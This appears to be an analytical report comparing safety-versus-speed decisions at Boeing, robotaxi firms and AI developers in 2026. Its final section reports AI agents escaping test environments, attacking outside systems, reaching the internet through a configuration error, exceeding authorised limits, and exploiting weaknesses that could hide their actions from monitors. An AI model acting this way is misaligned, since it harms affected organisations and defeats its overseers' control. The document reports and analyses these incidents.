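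A factory supervisor testified that he had asked a manager to halt production over safety concerns, as the military would, and that the manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". If the account is accurate, it suggests that production pressure was strong in the factory in 2018, but it does not explain why engineers had chosen years earlier to have MCAS rely on one sensor.

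Unlike many of the firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's study of workplace injuries, Boeing was not short of money. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. The pressure came mainly from the schedule and competition with Airbus, so extra cash alone would probably not have led to a safer design.

One case also can't show how often this kind of pressure leads to disaster. Airbus, competing for the same customers, also put new engines on an old design, and the A320neo did not suffer a comparable pair of crashes. Airbus's engineers may have made better decisions or had an easier aircraft to modify. To find out, researchers would need Airbus's internal emails and test records as well as Boeing's.

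## Driverless cars at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Boeing's internal records can't be compared with Airbus's, but the robotaxi industry allows a rough comparison between companies. Uber, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Google's sister company Waymo all developed self-driving taxis, and each had to decide how quickly to put them on public streets. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street. By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

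### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

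The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's software wasn't designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. It identified the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, waited one second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, but the car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

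Earlier decisions at Uber had left the car with few backups.

| Uber's decision | Reason given | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay emergency braking by one second | False alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres | Immediate braking in an emergency |
| Turn off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving | The two radar systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands | A separate system that could detect pedestrians |
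| Use one operator per car instead of two, from autumn 2017 | Uber could run more test cars, and a new tablet made note-taking easier | A second person watching the road |

The first two reasons are sensible on their own, since a car that brakes hard for false alarms is also dangerous. But Uber was relying on the operator to make up for both decisions, and then it halved the number of operators in each car. Rasmussen saw a similar pattern in the ferry disaster, where separate decisions combined in a way that nobody had examined. At Uber's self-driving unit, nobody was responsible for examining how such decisions combined. The unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that role. The NTSB attributes these gaps to a poor safety culture but records no specific reason for them.

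The delay and the limits on braking made a large difference. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the software brake harder. According to a simple physics calculation, those changes would have slowed the car to about 23 mph by the time it reached her. Volvo's own system might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but when a British research centre restaged the crash on a test track, an ordinary XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

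Uber also solved the radar problem after the crash. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. Nine months after the crash, it was testing with both systems switched on. The conflict was real, but some engineering work could have removed it before anyone died.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. In less than a year, the company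 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

Uber went back to two operators per car, added an alarm for operators who look away, and set up a separate safety department. It also cut its testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber over the death, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

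### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise was expanding quickly in San Francisco. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Days later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet there while the department investigated.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise calls that second collision unavoidable. But the car's software then misclassified it as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

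The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Self Drive News, it did so because Cruise failed to disclose some details of the crash in its first meetings with regulators. Cruise then halted its cars across the country, as Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports.

Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson (2024) in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude to regulators. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) emphasises a more favourable finding, that Cruise had not set out to mislead anyone. Cruise's staff had planned to rely on a video to inform officials,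 and didn't mention the dragging aloud. But in several meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing that part of the video clearly.

These findings should be read with some caution. Luu compared five news stories with the lawyers' report and thought that four were probably written by people who had not read it. Cruise and GM also paid for the investigation. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false crash report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000. Even if nobody planned to deceive regulators in those first meetings, regulators will see little difference between a company that lies and one that tells them only what they ask about or happen to notice.

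Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, because it had no driverless service while its main rival was growing. Besides the $500,000, Cruise paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024 and turned to technology for privately owned cars, according to a TechCrunch story cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash was therefore probably not the only reason, though the lost year would have made both problems worse.

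### How Waymo expanded

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Waymo (2023), its cars had driven a million miles without anyone at the wheel by early 2023, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. Waymo was still giving only about 10,000 rides a week that May.

Waymo then grew rapidly, reaching 250,000 weekly rides by April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and more than half a million by May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. In each new city, Waymo starts on closed courses and then tests on public roads in phases. It began carrying passengers on freeways only at the end of 2025.

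Waymo released its service in stages but still expanded quickly. After more than a decade of preparation, it multiplied its weekly rides by 50 in three years.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo has published more evidence about its crashes than its rivals have. Its researchers wrote most of the studies, some with the insurer Swiss Re. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the insurance results.

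| Miles without a human driver | Evidence | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crash reports | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 55% fewer reported to police |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer for property damage |
| 56.7 million | Crash reports, by type | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes |
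| 271 million (to June 2026) | Waymo's website | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened |

The insurance study is a useful check because claims don't depend on how Waymo classifies a crash. It also found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even newer human-driven cars with modern safety features.

Waymo says on its website that the 95% reduction equals 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that its cars had about three, compared with about 58 for average drivers over the same distance. Because three is such a small number, the estimate is uncertain. The true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

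Deaths are harder to judge. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, which is too few to compare reliably. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have cited two limitations, that catastrophic crashes are rare and that Waymo's cars drive only on roads it has already mapped. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates also consider the data incomplete.

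The comparison has also left out freeways, where Waymo's latest problems arose. Waymo based its human crash rates on surface streets, so a 95% reduction there doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways.

Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Whether the city's streets became safer depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. A ride that replaces a trip in a human-driven car probably prevents some injuries, but one that replaces a train journey adds a car to the road.

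### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one is usually present in thousands, whereas when one human driver misreads a road closure, others don't usually make the same mistake that day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that 100% of the 3,791 cars in one recall had the defect. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car at once, though it did this more successfully for some problems than for others.

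| Problem | Waymo's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed stopped school buses in Austin | Software update in November 2025, then a recall | At least five more violations, and a new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| A car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026 | New weather limits the same day, then a recall | Waymo was still working on a full remedy in May |
| Seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco in May 2026 | Freeway service paused, then a recall of 3,871 cars | Three cars entered another freeway construction zone in November |

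Austin's school district listed 19 violations, including one in which a car passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

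Waymo knew of at least 13 cases in which its cars had entered closed lanes, Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports. It updated the software and returned to freeways in July, starting in Phoenix. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", mainly because of the danger to construction workers, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states too. On 19 November, it filed two more recalls, including one for closed lanes, but it hadn't finished the fix for that problem.

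The freeway incidents injured nobody, so they were near misses. Waymo treated the first ones as warnings, stopping the service and telling regulators, which was a better response than that of the participants in the near-miss experiments. But it probably trusted the repair too soon. If cars enter a closed lane about once every two months on average, there is a 61% chance of a month without an incident even if the repair did nothing. To test the repair properly, Waymo would need to deliberately expose its cars to many unusual road closures.

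A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a parked car, and Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, but this still needs independent confirmation. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

California treated Waymo much less severely than Cruise. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can restrict part of a driverless service without closing it (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). Waymo could therefore continue on surface streets, where it was giving over half a million rides a week. Under rules like these, a company loses less by being open, because reporting a problem on one kind of road need not end its business on the others. In late November 2026,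 the freeway ban had no end date. The DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

### Tesla's different approach

Tesla uses cameras but not the laser sensors Waymo has, and gathers much of its data from customers who supervise its software in their own cars. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (2026) reports that NHTSA was evaluating the launch within a day. Federal records covering the first weeks list eight Cybercab crashes, four in the robotaxi service at 5 mph or less and four with a test driver. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* notes that Tesla withheld the descriptions of the four test crashes, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab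 Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports Tesla's claim of no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, a figure that excludes miles with a safety monitor on board. At the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, average drivers would have had less than one serious crash over that distance, so Tesla's record is still too short to show much.

### The case for releasing cars early

Delaying driverless cars can also lead to deaths that a safer alternative would have prevented, since Americans drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

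RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* modelled 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when driverless cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve. Over 15 years, releasing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that early release saved more lives over 30 years in every combination of assumptions explored. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

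A much simpler calculation shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose 35,000 people would die on American roads each year without driverless cars. Once released, driverless cars take over another 2.5% of all driving each year. If they go on sale now, they start 10% safer than human drivers and improve by five percentage points a year until they are 90% safer in year 17.

| Policy | Lives saved in 10 years | Lives saved in 30 years |
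|---|---|---|
| Release now | 19,000 | 330,000 |
| Wait for 90%, which takes until year 21 because developers learn more slowly without customers | 0 | 43,000 |
| Wait for 90%, which takes only until year 17 | 0 | 83,000 |
| The same, but people switch four times as fast because the cars are safer | 0 | 299,000 |

Cars that are 10% safer save few lives at first. Early release helps mainly by giving people more time to switch, so that many already use the cars by the time they are very safe. Faster learning matters less. The result is therefore most sensitive to how quickly people would adopt a safer car released later, and in the last row the advantage of early release almost disappears.

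An early disaster could also turn the public against the technology. If one happened after five years and kept all driverless cars off the road until year 26, early release would save only 15,000 lives, compared with 43,000 from waiting until year 21. But on these numbers, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a disaster was about 90% or higher. Backlash is therefore a weaker objection to early release than it first seems, at least when the only alternative is to wait two decades.

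A harder objection to answer is that nobody can tell when a car has become 10% safer. To detect a difference that small from deaths alone, a developer's cars would need to drive nearly 30 billion miles, over a hundred times as far as Waymo's had driven by June 2026. Crashes that set off an airbag would reveal it in a little over 200 million miles, but a car can have fewer of these crashes and still cause more deaths. In practice, a company has to release some cars to find out whether they are ready. This is close to Gans's argument for learning by use, and it favours starting with a few cars on slow roads, where the company can learn at less risk to other people.

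A lower overall death rate can also hide harm to people who would otherwise have been safe. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that fewer deaths overall would not justify moving risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians. Waymo's freeway problem illustrates this concern, because passengers get a faster trip while road workers bear much of the danger. Kalra and Groves count every death equally. That is reasonable for a policy meant to save as many lives as possible, but it doesn't settle who may impose a risk on whom.

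Waymo's own results support part of the case for early release. In the study of its first 7.1 million miles, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, far better than a 10% improvement. If that advantage was real, deploying the cars more slowly than necessary on those streets left people exposed to human drivers, who were more dangerous. But the advantage didn't carry over reliably to freeway construction zones, so the case for early release has to be made separately for each kind of road.

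### Caution or money

Waymo was more careful than Uber and has outlasted both Uber's project and Cruise, but this doesn't prove that it lasted because it was careful. Waymo is also owned by Alphabet, one of the world's most profitable companies. Around the end of 2025, Waymo was seeking over $15 billion from investors at a valuation near $100 billion, according to Hawkins's article. The earlier studies of American workplaces found that firms short of cash tend to have more injuries. A company with as much money as Waymo can afford to spend years on tests that earn nothing.

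Money alone can't explain the difference, because Cruise had the backing of one of the world's largest carmakers and still lost its permits. Telling regulators plainly that the car had dragged the woman would have cost Cruise almost nothing in cash. Uber's missing safeguards also seem cheap for a unit with more than 1,000 employees. It already had cameras facing its operators and needed only to pay someone to watch more of the recordings. Keeping a second operator in each car would have cost more, because Uber could run more test cars with one operator in each.

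Waymo's head start may matter as much as its money. Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, six years after Google began, so it had more reason to hurry. As in the race models, a leader can be careful without losing its place, while a company that is behind may feel it has to take risks to catch up. Waymo's caution could therefore be partly a result of its success. Its caution could also have helped it raise money, because investors and regulators are more willing to support a company with a good safety record.

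Luck probably played some part too, though less in what Cruise did after the crash. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a human driver when the crash happened. Average human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's comparison, so one crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous.

The best test of the two explanations would be a careful company with little money, but none of the three fits that description. Most plausibly, money made Waymo's caution possible but did not guarantee it. For example, Alphabet could afford to let Waymo suspend freeway service in every state while it worked on a remedy, though only California had ordered it to. A company that needed those fares to pay its staff would have found that much harder.

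## Decisions by AI developers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, like Waymo, had plenty of money in 2026, but neither had a comfortable lead over its rivals. Both paused some work that year after their AI agents got into other organisations' computers. Within weeks, both also released more powerful models, while their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

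In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major AI developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it to repeat whatever succeeded. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

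Six days after that run began, OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest danger level in its internal rules, for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Staging the release by function let OpenAI sell most of the product immediately, but it also made the public's protection depend on the refusals working.

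On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run began, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused far more than it had in August. It stopped training its most capable models, as well as tests and internal work in which those models could operate software tools. OpenAI said it restarted training and internal use on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from selling its existing models.

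During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted. Many of these weaknesses had presumably existed in August, so running the same exercise then might have prevented the September escape. Waymo made a similar mistake when it returned to freeways before it had properly tested its repair.

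OpenAI reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem extended well beyond the July test.

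At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned a public release in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best evidence that it would give up sales for safety. The flagship was finished or nearly finished, and no customer had yet been harmed. A month later, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would stay so until at least OpenAI's next generation. If that is right, shelving the model left OpenAI behind its main rival. But a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product. A wholesaler would not want an agent that pays suppliers it was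 told not to pay, so OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

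A company might want this change because, in the race models described earlier, a developer that stops alone loses its place while its rivals carry on creating much of the danger. In Gan's model, though, a lone slowdown achieved about a quarter of what a common rule did. The old pledge would also have mattered most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to skip safeguards. The new condition is hard for outsiders to check, because they would have to know how far ahead Anthropic is and what lead it counts as significant. In defence of the change, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does less harm by withdrawing it openly than by breaking it later.

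Anthropic then had incidents of its own during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. An error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

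On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers as part of its response, just under 3% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed a month later. Halting the evaluations prevents more accidents of this kind, but it also weakens a safety check, since Anthropic uses such tests to learn what its models can do before releasing them.

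Anthropic also delayed training a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. This delay doesn't seem to have followed a theft, so it is better evidence of foresight than the other pauses. But the weights are also among Anthropic's most valuable property, and it would have had good reason to protect them even if a thief could do no harm to anyone else.

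### A slowdown for everyone

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make their systems safer (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed that developers first let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and eventually countries would cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, backed the call the same day.

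Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI after Astra. Amodei was not breaking his word, because he had asked for a slowdown that everyone would join, but the release does show that Anthropic was largely unwilling to slow down while its rivals kept going. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion from the company's prospectus, which he reads as committing Anthropic to accept the evaluators but to go no further unless the whole industry does.

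A company that says it will slow down only if others do may be sincere, like the racing firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model that want a common rule. But a company with no intention of slowing down could safely say the same thing, as long as it expected the others to refuse.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner over an alleged deal of this kind. Developers therefore have good reason to want the government involved before they coordinate, though each company can still slow down on its own.

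Smaller developers object that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. He expects that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes a similar complaint about a slowdown that companies arrange privately. Both have a commercial interest in saying so, but they are probably right about a rule that holds every developer at its current level. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller firms catch up. The leaders would also lose more under it, so their support for it would be better evidence that they mean what they say.

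Another objection is that Chinese developers would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held finished models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. On this estimate, fear of China is a weak reason to rush a release, though it is a somewhat better reason not to slow research.

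Google and Meta took different positions on whether the industry should slow down together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supports a coordinated slowdown. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September with restricted access at first, and it was still under evaluation in late October, according to Mowshowitz. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that a coordinated slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If those concerns were the main reason, Meta's delay is an example of a company slowing down without waiting for an agreement.

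### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to US regulators in June, before the July attack, and published a version on 26 October. It listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reports that the price closed at $97.17 that day.

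A prospectus is a useful source on incentives, but its warnings are weak evidence of what will happen, because companies list almost every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The figures for revenue and contracts are more informative.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. Anthropic also warns that pauses in training could delay revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that reading is right, a delay would do more harm, because a developer that fell behind would also have a weaker model to help it catch up. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warns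 that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. If a new model were late, most customers would probably keep using the older one for a while, so the company would lose less than 80% of its sales. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, which is about 14% growth a month. If that growth continued and depended entirely on new models, a month's delay would push all later sales back by a month and reduce fourth-quarter revenue by about $3 billion, from $24.9 billion to $21.9 billion. The true loss would probably be smaller, because growth had already slowed from 145% in the second quarter.

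At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares it owes to staff. The table compares that value with the cost of a month's delay. It shows how much the delay would have to reduce the chance of a company-destroying failure for the owners to benefit, counting only their own losses.

| What happens during a month's delay | Cost to Anthropic | Reduction in the chance of ruin that would justify it |
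|---|---|---|
| Sales move back by a month, for one quarter | $3 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| A rival permanently takes 1% of Anthropic's business | $15 billion | 1 percentage point |
| A rival permanently takes 10% | $150 billion | 10 percentage points |

The incentive to release early therefore depends heavily on whether customers come back. None of the leading developers has held first place in the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak, which suggests that customers move between them. If so, a short delay does a developer much less harm than the companies' talk of a race implies. A delay would matter more if the winner could use its AI to pull permanently ahead, as Anthropic seems to expect.

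Anthropic has also promised to buy large amounts of computing power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. The 12-month amount averages about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that several agreements with SpaceX will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. SpaceX's own AI business competes with Anthropic.

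Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the computers, so lost sales cost it more. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Anthropic could cancel unneeded computing, a delay that lost $100 of sales might save up to $55 and reduce profit by as little as $45. If it has to pay anyway, it loses the full $100. The real difference would be smaller, because part of the computing is used for training and Anthropic could use idle machines for research or safety tests.

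But short delays don't threaten Anthropic's survival. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing and a private sale of shares should have added about $105 billion, so it could pay for the next year's commitments more than three times over. The firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, by contrast, were short of cash. Over several years the pressure on Anthropic is much stronger, because it can meet the rest of its commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money.

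The founders' control should make it easier for Anthropic to accept a bad quarter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects the majority of the board. The directors must also balance shareholders' interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the founders for missing a forecast. The threat of being replaced is one reason managers in Stein's model might care so much about today's share price.

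But the founders' control protects whatever they decide, including a decision to race. According to Mowshowitz, they can also overrule the trust with the help of employees. Most shareholders can't sell all their shares at once, and the co-founders may have to wait up to a year. That gives them a personal interest in the share price next autumn. A disaster before then would lower the price, but so would losing customers to OpenAI. If they sell early, a danger that takes five years to appear would have much less effect on what they receive.

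### Real costs or late repairs

The table lists the main decisions. Neither company has published the cost of its pauses, so the costs are described in words.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Likely cost | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Concern about falling behind rivals | Still in force | None to Anthropic, which avoids possible future delays | Development continued |
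| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Later improvements to its newest models | Training resumed |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run | Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August | A later start for its biggest training effort | The run began |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training | Its models got into outside systems | Several weeks for the training | Staff time and slower progress | Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
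| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber functions (September) | Its own "Critical" rating | No fixed end | Some sales to security customers | The rest of Astra went on sale |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its best models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Delayed research and possibly idle computers | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No new date at the time | Sales from a flagship due in October | OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol |
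| Anthropic delays a new base model | Risk of theft | More than a month | A later start for a future product | Sales of existing models continued |

These decisions cost the companies money and delayed their work. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models twice within two months, and it gave up the October release of a flagship even though its main competitor had a strong new product. Anthropic delayed a new base model, although the same prospectus shows how much of its revenue depends on recent models. If the companies cared only about speed, they could have repaired their systems while training continued.

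The two OpenAI pauses with a known length total only 25 days, though. Even the shorter of Amodei's figures, one extra year, is about 15 times as long. The comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI paused to repair specific faults and Amodei wants time for research, but if his view of the danger is right, 25 days is a small start. Astra went on sale within two months of the attack. Anthropic listed its shares five months after it submitted the draft, despite the events in between.

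OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. Altman cited the dangers of AI, and Saini and Wang report that he called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Yeni Şafak gives a different reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how investors would receive Anthropic. Both reasons could be true. The delay means OpenAI will spend longer without a public share price to protect, but it has not stopped the company from training new models.

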